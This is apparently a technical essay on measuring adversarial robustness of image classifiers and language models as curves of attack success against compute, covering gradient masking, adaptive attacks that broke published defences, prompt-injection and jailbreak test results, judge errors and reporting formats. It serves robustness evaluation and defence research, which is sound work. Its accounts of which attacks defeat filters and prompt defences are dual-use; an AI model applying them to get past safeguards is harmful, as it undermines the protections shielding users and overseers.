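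The fitted levels also depend on the judge. One judge flagged 4.4% of the answers as harmful, while another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. In a blind human audit, 14% of the first judge's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the second's. Biroli's formula forecast flags well with either judge, even though most of the first judge's flags were mistakes.

His model also gives a reason curves can cross. Suppose every attempt on one language model has a 2% chance of success. On another, each attempt has a 20% chance for half the requests and a 0.1% chance for the other half.

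| Attempts per request | Uniform model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 45% |
| 200 | 98% | 59% |

The uniform model is safer against an attacker with ten attempts but much less safe against one with 200. A score at ten attempts would therefore rank the two models wrongly for an attacker with 200, and no statistical correction to that score alone could reveal the error.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, to attack success against compute. They covered four classes of attack and, like Ehghaghi and colleagues, found that rewording the request tends to need less compute than optimising it numerically. Their curve and the power law can look similar over a short range of compute but give different success rates beyond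 it, because a saturating curve can level off below complete success, whereas the power law always approaches 100%.

### The defender's own reasoning compute

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, so the defender can also use more compute. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the effort of both attacker and defender in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, using two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Depending on the attack, they measured the attacker's effort by the length of the adversarial text, the number of queries or optimisation steps, or the number of instructions hidden in a web page.

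More reasoning usually made attacks less successful on tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic problems with misleading text inserted and web searches in which a page contained an instruction to output a fixed word. In many of these settings the attack success rate fell towards zero, although in some it first rose, perhaps because the model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

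For some requests for harmful help, however, an automated attacker's success rate did not fall as the model's reasoning increased. The attacker often found a wording that the model could answer without clearly breaking the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, whom more time helps to apply a clear law correctly but not to fix a law with loopholes. This matters for the risk–compute curves above because HarmBench and JailbreakBench consist of harmful requests, some of which are equally hard to classify.

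Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, also found that more reasoning made smaller open models more robust, but only when the reasoning was hidden from the attacker. When the attacker could read it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, because the model can then still recognise what the attacked input contains.

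Reasoning also complicates the compute axis. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 160 TFLOPs, while a whole template attempt without reasoning takes about 36. If the evaluator counts the reasoning as the attacker's compute, the curve moves to the right by a factor of more than five, even if each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. Counting it this way is fair for an attacker who runs a copy of the model. An attacker who pays an online service a flat fee per query would pay the same as before, and the company running the service would pay for the extra reasoning on ordinary requests too. Zaremba and colleagues avoid the problem by plotting the defender's compute on its own axis.

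## Errors in an estimated curve

A measured frontier includes only the attacks that somebody ran, so it tends to understate the success rate an attacker can reach with a given amount of compute and overstate the compute needed to reach a given success rate. Running the attacks longer does not remove this error if they all share a weakness, as could happen with the gradient-based attacks that Scionis and colleagues used.

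### Gradient masking

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless without making the classifier harder to fool. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three common causes. Some defences contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others make random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice is wrong for the next. Defences that use a long chain of computations can produce extremely small or extremely large gradients.

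Gradient masking makes an attack search in the wrong directions, so its success rate stays low however many passes it uses. On a plot of success against compute, this looks like real robustness, and the compute needed to reach 50% success appears enormous or infinite. Another method might succeed with far fewer passes.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe a defence whose developers misjudged how much compute an attack would need. The defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers called an attack that accounted for many of these random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran such an attack by averaging the gradient over random choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

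Gradient masking can still increase the compute an attack needs. One attack on a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network averaged ten gradients at every step, which takes about ten times as much compute as an ordinary gradient attack with the same number of steps.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a more extreme case. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to an image make the class scores jump. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported a robust accuracy of 50.0% after attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues tried 400 steps, but the attack still did not reliably increase the classifier's error. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each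 of 100 steps, and robust accuracy fell to 0.16%.

That attack computes up to two million gradients per image, or about four million passes. An evaluation that stopped at 12,000 passes could have missed the weakness. But four million is only what the first successful attack used. Tramèr and colleagues were not trying to minimise compute, and they leave open whether ordinary gradient descent would work with a smooth approximation of the defence.

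### Attacks fitted to the defence

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the defences masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The other two relied on adversarial training, and their developers' claims held up.

By 2020, nearly all developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke all 13 defences they chose from recent conferences, using only known techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so the result does not show that every defence fails. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026)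 notes that adversarial training has continued to withstand adaptive attacks, although it scales poorly to large models and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in language models. Most of the 12 defences they studied had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which often used a fixed list of old attacks. Some of the defences are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email.

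| Class of defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt (three defences) | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks (three) | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters (four) | Over 90% on three, 71% on the fourth |
| Hidden checks (two) | 95% on one; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task for the other |

For one of the hidden checks, the attack's success rate rose from 76% to 95% when it used the defence's design. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants in the human competition collectively succeeded every time.

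These results show how high the curves can go, but not how much compute that takes, because Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break.

### What the usual checks can rule out

Running an attack until its success rate levels off shows that the evaluator did not stop it too early, but not that the attack suits the defence, because the success rate also levels off when masked gradients steer the attack in the wrong direction. Evaluations that use gradient search on language models often omit even this check. Ehghaghi and colleagues, for example, stopped after 2% of the usual number of steps and tested a quarter as many candidates per step as the original version, or 0.5% as many in total.

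Using several kinds of attack can reveal a failure that affects only one of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- a single-step attack beats one with many steps;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box attack;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss;
- a much larger perturbation size does not raise the success rate;
- an attack with no limit on perturbation size still fails on some images.

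A classifier can mask gradients without showing any of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to mistake the list for a conclusive test.

The signs are also harder to interpret for language models. Templates beat gradient search on all nine models that Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked directly. If a black-box attack beat a gradient attack on an image classifier, that would suggest masked gradients, but for language models a likelier explanation is short runs combined with the difficulty of using gradients to choose words. The test that removes the limit on perturbation size has no equivalent, because prompts already have no such limit and nobody knows what success rate a perfect attack would reach.

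An attack designed for a particular defence can find weaknesses that standard attacks miss, but it may fail only because its designer lacked time or ideas. A report should therefore state how much time people spent designing attacks and whether those people were independent of the defence's developers.

### Work factor and bits of security

Cryptographers also measure a system's security by its work factor, the least effort needed to break it. The effort used in any successful attack is therefore an upper bound on the work factor. Similarly, the compute to 50% risk that Ehghaghi and colleagues report is an upper bound on the least compute needed to reach that risk.

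Cryptographers often express the work factor in bits. If an attack costs T and succeeds with probability p, then

bits of security = minimum over all attacks of log₂(T/p).

Each extra bit doubles the cost per success. For example, an attacker who tries T of the 2¹²⁸ possible values of a 128-bit key succeeds with probability T/2¹²⁸. T/p is then 2¹²⁸ for every T, so the system has 128 bits of security against this attack. One number describes the whole curve because success is proportional to cost. (For tasks where a blind guess is right half the time, cryptographers measure success by the improvement over guessing.)

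The ratio T/p is the compute cost per success. If attacks break defence X 60% of the time at a cost of 1 and defence Y 70% of the time at a cost of 10, the ratio is 1.7 for X and 14.3 for Y, so Y has about 3.1 more bits of security. That comparison is fair for an attacker who wants many successes on any targets, but it leaves out that attackers who can spend 10 on each target succeed more often against Y.

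The same calculation, dividing total compute by success, gives a rough figure of about 44 to 47 bits, counted in FLOPs, for the template attack on all nine language models, as estimated from the published efficiencies. If the published compute figures are too low by a factor of four, every estimate rises by two bits. Safety training added about half a bit to Qwen3-4B. All nine estimates are more than 80 bits below a 128-bit key, and the real gap is wider because testing a key takes many elementary operations.

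A larger number would still not mean the same as it does in cryptography. Estimates for ciphers also rest on the best known attacks, and they sometimes fall, but they have support that machine learning lacks:

- **An adjustable parameter.** Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of an exhaustive search and costs the user almost nothing. No known setting of a neural network does this.
- **Reductions.** For many systems, cryptographers have proved that an efficient attack would also solve a mathematical problem that people have long tried and failed to solve efficiently. Defences of neural networks have no such proofs.
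- **Long scrutiny of a fixed target.** Many experts attack the same few standards for decades, while developers replace models and defences within months.

Certification gives a stronger guarantee than a work factor, because it holds however much compute the attacker uses. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that the distances certified by randomised smoothing, a leading method, are typically smaller than changes people cannot see.

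### Test items and random seeds

Random error is easier to estimate than the error from a missing attack, but it can be much smaller. With 1,000 test images, the usual 95% interval around the 50.0% robust accuracy reported for k-Winners-Take-All would have been about 47% to 53%, but the true value was at most about 0.2%.

If an evaluator tests n independent items once each and the success rate is p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% success, that is 10 percentage points either way for 100 items, 7 for 200 and 3 for 1,000. An error in the success rate also causes an error in the estimated compute. If a curve rises by 10 points each time the compute doubles, a 7-point error changes the estimated compute needed to reach 50% by a factor of about 1.6.

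*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) studies rare failures, for which small tests are especially weak evidence. If an attack fails on all 200 items, its true success rate could be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Comparing two models on the same items is more precise than comparing them on separate samples, because only items where their outcomes differ affect the gap. If there are d such items, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 1.96·√d items. Under the ℓ1 norm, the Wang classifier led the Chen classifier by nine images out of 1,000 after 12,000 passes. That lead is within the margin of error if their outcomes differed on more than about 20 images.

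Random seeds add a separate error, because another run of the same attack may break different items. Suppose the attack breaks item i with probability q_i in one run, and the evaluator makes S runs on each item. The variance of the measured success rate is then

[Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]/S] / n.

More runs reduce only the second term. The table assumes that q is 90% for half the items and 10% for the rest.

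| Items | Runs per item | Total runs | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±6.9 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | ±5.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | ±2.5 |

Testing 1,000 items once is much more informative here than testing 200 items ten times, and it takes half as many runs.

Ehghaghi and colleagues made ten runs on each of 200 requests and report margins of about two points, such as 50% ± 2 for templates on the SFT version of Tulu 3. By this formula, a margin that small would require all 200 requests to be almost equally hard. That is unlikely, since the compute needed differed about fivefold between categories of request on another model. They resampled requests and then combined the results across seeds, so the published margins probably mostly reflect variation between seeds. If so, they show how much the result would change if someone repeated the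 attack on the same requests rather than on new ones.

An evaluator should also fix the number of items in advance. Wurth and colleagues point out that stopping when the data look convincing changes what many statistical statements mean. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, checking the results at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant difference raises the rate to about 14%.

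### Judge mistakes

With language models, the judge adds an error that more items do not reduce. Let r be the true success rate for single answers, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

t·r + f·(1 − r).

In their example, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. An evaluator who knows t and f can calculate the true rate r as (measured rate − f)/(t − f). To estimate t and f, the evaluator needs people to check a sample of answers separately for each model and attack.

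A judge's false positives add up over repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and these mistakes are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 100 attempts. Because the false successes accumulate gradually, the curve rises with compute just as a real one would. Judge errors can therefore raise the measured frontier above the true one.

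*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22%, although the text gives the share as 78%. The lower figure fits the paper's statement that people chose the most harmless rating most often. In one comparison, the attack that samples many randomly altered requests had the highest reported success rate of any attack tested, but the lowest after correction for false positives.

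Other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. This result overstates how bad judges usually are, because the first judge had already removed the answers it considered safe, including the obvious refusals. People did not check the removed answers, so the study doesn't measure how many real successes the first judge missed.

The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being correct, five flags would include at least one real success 71% of the time, and ten would do so 92% of the time. But flags on the same request probably share the same mistake, so checking some answers by hand is safer. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

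### Runs that end before success

If every run has the same compute limit, runs that reach the limit without success do not affect the curve below it, and the curve ends at the limit.

Runs that stop at different points need more care. Suppose an attack on 100 requests breaks 20 within ten queries, and a computer fault then ends 40 of the remaining runs. The other 40 continue to 100 queries and break ten more requests. If the fault struck at random, counting the interrupted runs as failures gives a success rate at 100 queries that is too low (30%), and leaving them out gives one that is too high (30/60, or 50%).

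The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, multiplies the survival rates of successive stages. Here, 80% of requests survived the first stage, and 75% of those still under attack survived the second. The estimated attack success rate is therefore 1 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 40%.

This estimate requires the interruptions to be unrelated to how hard the requests are. Account bans do not meet that condition if the most suspicious requests trigger them. If the attacker cannot open another account, the evaluator should count a ban as a failure.

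### Picking the best of many attacks

A frontier that picks the attack with the highest measured success rate at each amount of compute tends to favour lucky attacks. Suppose 20 attacks have a true success rate of 50%. If each is tested on its own random sample of 200 items, the best measured rate will average about 57%. If they are all tested on the same items and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, it will average about 55%. The measured frontier is then too high for these attacks, although an attack outside the pool could still be above it.

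Choosing the best answer to each request doesn't introduce selection bias, because an attacker can also generate all the answers and choose the best. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an attack that samples 392 answers per request and has a reported success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for a gradient search that gets one answer. The 89% should be plotted at 392 queries. Similarly, an evaluator who runs 20 attacks on every image can report the share of images broken by at least one attack without selection bias, provided the passes used by all 20 are counted.

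The simplest way to avoid the bias is to choose the attacks using half the items and measure their success on the other half. The estimate is then unbiased for the chosen attacks, but with 200 items it uses only 100. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers much of the lost precision.

### Drawing a confidence band

An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of covering the whole curve needs a simultaneous band, which is wider than separate 95% intervals at each compute level. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) derives such bands for a similar curve, which plots the best result found against the number of attempts to tune a model's settings. The derivation does not assume any particular distribution of scores.

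One attack's success curve is the cumulative distribution of the cost at which items break, so a standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives a simple simultaneous band. With n independent items, one run per item and K attacks chosen in advance, all K true curves are within

±√(ln(2K/0.05)/(2n))

of the measured ones with at least 95% probability. If every curve is within this margin, so is the highest curve at each cost, and the band therefore allows for picking the best attack.

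| Items | One attack | Frontier of 20 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±9.6 points | ±12.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±5.8 points |

The formula works only if the horizontal axis is a cost limit for each item, and it tends to give wide bands because it allows for the worst case. Resampling can give narrower bands, and it also works for average cost and repeated runs.

1. For every attack, item and run, record the cost of the first success or the point at which the run stopped.
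2. Draw n items at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all the runs on an item together, and use the same draw for every attack and model.
3. Recompute the success rates and average costs, choose the best attacks again, and draw the new frontier.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times.
5. At each cost, take the middle 95% of the success rates. This gives an interval for that cost alone.
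6. For a simultaneous band, divide each resampled frontier's distance from the original by the standard error at that cost, and note the largest value anywhere on the curve. The band extends c standard errors either way, where 95% of these largest values are below c.

If the runs on different items are independent, step 2 already includes the randomness of the runs, because that randomness contributes to the differences between items. Drawing new runs within each item would count it twice. But if one run affects many items, for example when one search produces text that the attacker uses on every request, the evaluator should randomly draw whole runs as well as items.

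Resampling does not remove the selection bias. When several attacks are nearly tied, each resample again favours the lucky ones, so the resampled frontiers are on average higher than the original. That gap is a rough estimate of how far the original is above the true frontier of the same attacks, and the evaluator can subtract it. Splitting the items is more reliable if there are enough of them.

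Resampled frontiers also give an interval for the compute needed to reach a target attack success rate. Template attacks on the SFT version of Tulu 3 succeeded on almost exactly 50% of requests after ten steps, so many resamples would never reach 50%. The interval for the compute needed to reach 50% should therefore have a finite lower end and an upper end marked "not reached", instead of the published 52.4 ± 5.0 TFLOPs.

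## Whether benchmarks should publish curves

The case for publishing curves instead of single scores has four premises: a single score leaves out real differences between models, those differences would change someone's decision, evaluators can measure a curve accurately enough, and they can afford to do so. The evidence for these premises differs between image classifiers and language models.

### What benchmarks and developers publish

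RobustBench ranks more than 120 image classifiers by their results under AutoAttack at one perturbation size for each norm. Its maintainers invite adaptive attacks that might lower a score, but don't use them as the standard test because such attacks take a lot of time and, by definition, can't be standardised.

Benchmarks for attacks on language models include HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that most benchmarks in this field give attack success under a fixed limit on queries or steps.

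Some developers publish several points on the curve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a language model released in September, includes prompt injection tests run by Gray Swan, a security company. Gray Swan used 1,804 known attacks in 37 scenarios and estimated how often an attacker would succeed within 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt (%) | 10 attempts (%) | 15 attempts (%) |
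|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

The best result for another developer's model was 9.2% after 15 attempts, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

In Anthropic's tests of coding agents, an automated attacker makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success. If the attempts don't build on one another, these figures are the two ends of a curve of attack success against number of attempts, at 1 attempt and at 200.

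Developers do not all report robustness the same way. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's for GPT-5 and found that Anthropic relied on success rates over many attempts, while OpenAI reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks.

Some capability results are already reported alongside cost. Anthropic reports that its September model matches or exceeds Fable 5 on coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task. A customer who saw only the scores might notice a tie or a small gain and miss the savings. But a customer knows the prices and chooses how much to spend, whereas an evaluator of robustness has to guess which attacks exist and how much an attacker will spend on them.

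### Differences that a single figure leaves out

A compute axis would show little for image classifiers under the ℓ∞ norm, judging by the results of Scionis and colleagues. Between 4,000 and 12,000 passes, robust accuracy at the standard perturbation size stayed the same for 17 of their 30 classifiers, including three that were already at zero. The average drop was 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 under ℓ2 and 1.2 under ℓ1, a norm that RobustBench does not cover.

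Rankings of image classifiers change far more with the perturbation size and the norm than with the attack's compute. Image-classifier benchmarks therefore have more reason to publish robustness–perturbation curves than curves of attack success against compute.

Success against language models can keep rising for much longer. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%, so extrapolating from the single-attempt rate gives a fair estimate for ten attempts but greatly overestimates success at 100.

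Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200, so a single average over the two settings would not describe either accurately.

Measuring at more points does not always add information about the ranking. In Gray Swan's test of the three Claude models, the order is the same after 1, 10 and 15 attempts, so a reader who only wants to know which is safest could use any one column. Opus 5's attack success rate is four to five times that of Fable 5.1 in each column.

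If a benchmark publishes only the two ends of a curve, readers may not be able to estimate the middle. In one of the coding tests, 12.8% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and 36 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. If those 36 scenarios were equally easy, an attacker with ten attempts would break about 71% of all scenarios. If instead every attempt succeeded on four scenarios and only 3.5% of attempts succeeded on each of the other 32, the two published figures would be the same, but an attacker with ten attempts would break only about 34% of all scenarios.

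### Whether the differences would change a decision

Anthropic can add a filter that inspects text from outside sources before the model acts on it. In the coding tests, whether the filter is worth adding depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Against the strongest attacker in these tests, it reduced the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%, but the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts fell only from 38 to 36.

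The filter is therefore very useful against an attacker who gets one attempt but nearly useless against one who gets 200. A company that saw only the first result might rely on the filter alone, and a company that saw only the second might not bother with it. A company that saw both could tell that the filter works best with a limit on attempts, such as suspending an account after a few suspicious requests.

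Both sorts of attacker are plausible. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, making one attempt at each. It also argues that real attackers rarely get many attempts at one target, because they don't know exactly how the target is set up and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

Within the range that Scionis and colleagues tested, showing compute would rarely change which image classifier a reader chooses. Under ℓ∞, the classifier with the highest robust accuracy at the standard perturbation size was the same after 4,000 and 12,000 passes, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. The choice might depend on compute at much lower budgets, which their curves do not cover.

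Neither Scionis and colleagues nor Ehghaghi and colleagues followed a company choosing a model. The evidence is about decisions that ought to change, and it is much stronger for language models.

### How accurately evaluators can measure a curve

Gray Swan recently built a stronger version of its automated attacker for coding agents, using more training and more varied attacks. Both versions had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios, which Gray Swan had also used to train them. The table gives Anthropic's results without the filter, for models that reason before they act.

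| Model | Older attacker: attempts that succeed | Older: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeed | Stronger: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 | 56.87% | 38 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 | 86.87% | 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 | 90.93% | 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 | 19.47% | 36 |

With the stronger attacker, the success rate per attempt on Opus 5 rose by a factor of 34, although the model had not changed. Opus 5 also went from safer than Fable 5.1 to less safe. Recording more attempts with the older attacker, however many, would not have produced a curve close to the stronger attacker's.

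Part of the reversal comes from how Anthropic deploys the models. When a safety classifier flags a request for Fable 5.1, the system can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The older model answered 95% of the requests in the first test and about 64% in the second, and all the successful attacks were among the requests it answered. The figures for Fable 5.1 therefore describe a system of several models, and changing the classifier could shift the curve even if Fable 5.1 stayed the same.

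Random error is large too. For one attack on 40 independent scenarios, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a simultaneous 95% band of about 21 percentage points either way. The band accounts only for error from the choice of scenarios, and the stronger attacker's results are far outside it.

More scenarios would narrow the band but might not settle every comparison. Wurth and colleagues compared optimisation algorithms at many budgets and found that the number of problems needed to tell them apart varied severalfold between repetitions. If they had fixed the number at 1,000 in advance, some pairs would have remained undecided in nearly half of the repetitions. Benchmark maintainers should therefore be able to mark a comparison between two models as undecided, and should focus their remaining effort on those pairs.

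For image classifiers, strong attacks give similar estimates of robust accuracy under ℓ∞ but need different amounts of compute. Pan and colleagues matched AutoAttack's success with less than a tenth of the passes. A benchmark can therefore measure attack success well at the high-budget end of the curve, but any published estimate of the compute needed to break a classifier may be ten times too high.

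A single figure has the same weakness, since 2.68% described Opus 5 poorly with or without a curve. But a curve also makes it tempting to treat the compute needed for the best known attack as a fixed property of the model.

### What a curve costs to measure

Often the evaluator already has the data. Anthropic's coding test consists of 8,000 attempts on each model, 200 for each of 40 scenarios. If the order of the attempts doesn't matter, the success rate within k attempts is

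ASR(k) = (1/S) · Σ [1 − C(n − c_s, k) / C(n, k)],

where S is the number of scenarios, n the number of attempts at each, c_s the number of successes in scenario s, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. For a scenario with 20 successes in 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is about 66%. If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, the evaluator should count successes in the order in which they happened.

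Anthropic could use either method to publish the success rate at every number of attempts from 1 to 200 without running more tests. A single run of an attack on an image classifier can also give the whole curve.

Costs rise when the evaluator adds more kinds of attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran all three of their attacks once in 4 to 12 GPU-hours per model, which is at most $12 at a dollar per GPU-hour. But a full gradient search tests about 200 times as many candidates as theirs did, so it would take roughly 600 to 2,000 GPU-hours per model if running time grows in proportion. A large company can easily afford that, but a student comparing ten models might not.

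Before Scionis and colleagues could choose a good combination of attacks, they had to run every attack in the pool they built on the reference classifiers, and the stated limit of 12,000 passes does not include these runs. Because they saved the results, adding a new attack requires only that attack's own runs. A public archive of such results would spread the computation across everyone who uses the benchmark.

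### Objections and replies

People who use leaderboards usually want a ranking. A buyer with dozens of candidates needs one, and so does a program that tunes a defence automatically. Wurth and colleagues accept an area score only for that second use. A benchmark that publishes curves can still rank models by attack success rate at a stated budget and let readers change the budget. If two curves cross, the order of the two models depends on the budget, so the leaderboard should show which budget it uses. Li and colleagues note that a plot gives no quantitative comparison, so these readers also need the points in a table.

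Some researchers think that a security standard should ignore compute cost, because a defence that can be broken with a day's computation is not secure. They are right about harms where one success is a disaster, and for those a defender should look only at the highest success rate that any attack reaches. A published cost–success frontier still shows that figure at its right-hand end. No practical benchmark has ignored compute cost entirely, and Croce and colleagues set out to measure robustness "within a reasonable computational budget". The main danger is that a developer whose model always breaks eventually will advertise the compute needed to break it instead of the success rate. A benchmark can prevent this by printing the success rate at the highest budget first, in the same size of type as the compute figure.

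Curves go out of date as attacks improve, and so does a success rate at one fixed budget, as the results for Opus 5 illustrate. The frontier is easier to update than a score from a fixed attack, because a new attack can only raise it or leave it unchanged, apart from random error, and the older runs remain useful. Updating works well for open models, which anyone can attack again years later. If a developer withdraws a commercial model, its curve stays as it was at the last test.

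A more serious worry is that developers will learn to raise the measured attack compute without making their models safer. They could block the few low-compute templates in the benchmark, which would move the left-hand end of the frontier but leave close variants working. They could also make each pass slower, or add the random components and internal loops that RobustBench excludes. A leaderboard that rewarded high attack compute would encourage such designs.

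A benchmark can make such tricks less rewarding by keeping some attacks secret and giving outside researchers time to design new ones for each defence. It should also report attempts or passes beside FLOPs, so that a model that merely takes longer to run does not look harder to break. As with area scores, the evaluator should fix the axis and the cap before seeing the results.

The attack pool can be unfair even if no developer tries to influence it. Gray Swan collects its attacks in public competitions, and the models targeted there usually do worse on the resulting benchmark because the attacks were designed for them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targeted. Any benchmark built from attacks on particular models needs a similar rule, or at least a list of those models.

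Publishing how much compute an attack needs might help criminals choose the easiest model to attack. An ordinary table of success rates already does that to some extent, and neither figure includes the attack itself. Detailed breakdowns are riskier. For example, a table of the compute that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured for each kind of request would show attackers which kind takes the least. A benchmark could send such a table to the developer first and publish it after the developer fixes the weakness. For language models, it should also leave prompts and answers out of the public data.

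Small research groups cannot run every attack to the highest compute budget, but they can stop at a lower cap and label it, and a richer group can later continue from the saved runs. They can also reject weak candidates early. They should not extend the curve beyond their last measurement, because the curves that researchers have fitted to short runs give conflicting predictions for higher budgets.

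### A reporting format

The example below uses an invented language model, tested on 1,000 harmful requests with one run per attack. The cost limit applies to each request separately. The band covers all four attacks in the pool at every cost. Its width, 5 points either way, comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.

| Cost limit (TFLOPs per request) | Best attack | Success (%) | 95% band (%) |
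|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Templates | 12 | 7–17 |
| 200 | Templates | 21 | 16–26 |
| 1,000 | Rewriting | 38 | 33–43 |
| 5,000 | Adaptive | 54 | 49–59 |
| 20,000 (cap) | Adaptive | 63 | 58–68 |

The rest of the report could be this short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Success at the cap | 63% (58–68) |
| Cost to reach 25% success | 360 TFLOPs (180 to 600) |
| Cost to reach 60% success | 14,000 TFLOPs (5,600 to not reached) |
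| Cost includes | The target with its reasoning, the attacker model, and any judge that the attack consults, with a separate total for each |
| Cost leaves out | The judge that only scores the results, and 30 hours of labour to design the adaptive attack |
| Second unit | Queries, with at most 100 per request |
| System tested | Model version, reasoning setting, filters, and the share of requests that another model answered |
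| Attack pool | Templates, rewriting, tree search, and an adaptive attack by an outside team |
| Date of the attacks | October 2026 |
| Judge | Automatic, with error rates estimated from 400 answers that people checked |
| Raw traces | For each attack and request, the cost and queries at the first success or at the end of the run |

The ranges for the two compute costs come from the band. The top reaches 25% at 180 TFLOPs and the bottom at 600 TFLOPs. For the 60% target, the bottom of the band is still at 58% when the test ends, so the range has no upper limit. The band does not account for judge errors or attacks outside the pool.

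Different readers would use different rows. A company that can cut attackers off at 200 TFLOPs per request should plan for an attack success rate of about 21%. One that cannot tolerate a single harmful answer should start from 63%, and even that may be too low, because the rate rose by 9 points between 5,000 and 20,000 TFLOPs and was still rising when the test ended.

The entry for the system tested is included because it is easy to get wrong. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier runs on Claude models, labelled as having no reasoning, had used reasoning because a default setting had changed. Publishing the settings and raw traces gives outsiders a chance to find such errors.

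For an image classifier, passes can replace TFLOPs, and the report should give robust accuracy at several perturbation sizes for each norm tested.

### When one number is enough

One value, reported with the number of passes, is enough for a leaderboard when the curve is flat over every relevant compute budget, as it nearly is for image classifiers under ℓ∞ between 4,000 and 12,000 passes. One value is also enough for certified accuracy, which holds however much compute an attacker uses.

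A single number is also enough when a decision depends on one known budget. If a service blocks every account after ten attempts, and attackers cannot open new accounts, its operator needs only the success rate at ten attempts. An automatic search for better defences needs a single objective too, though the person who runs it should check the whole curve of the defence it finds.

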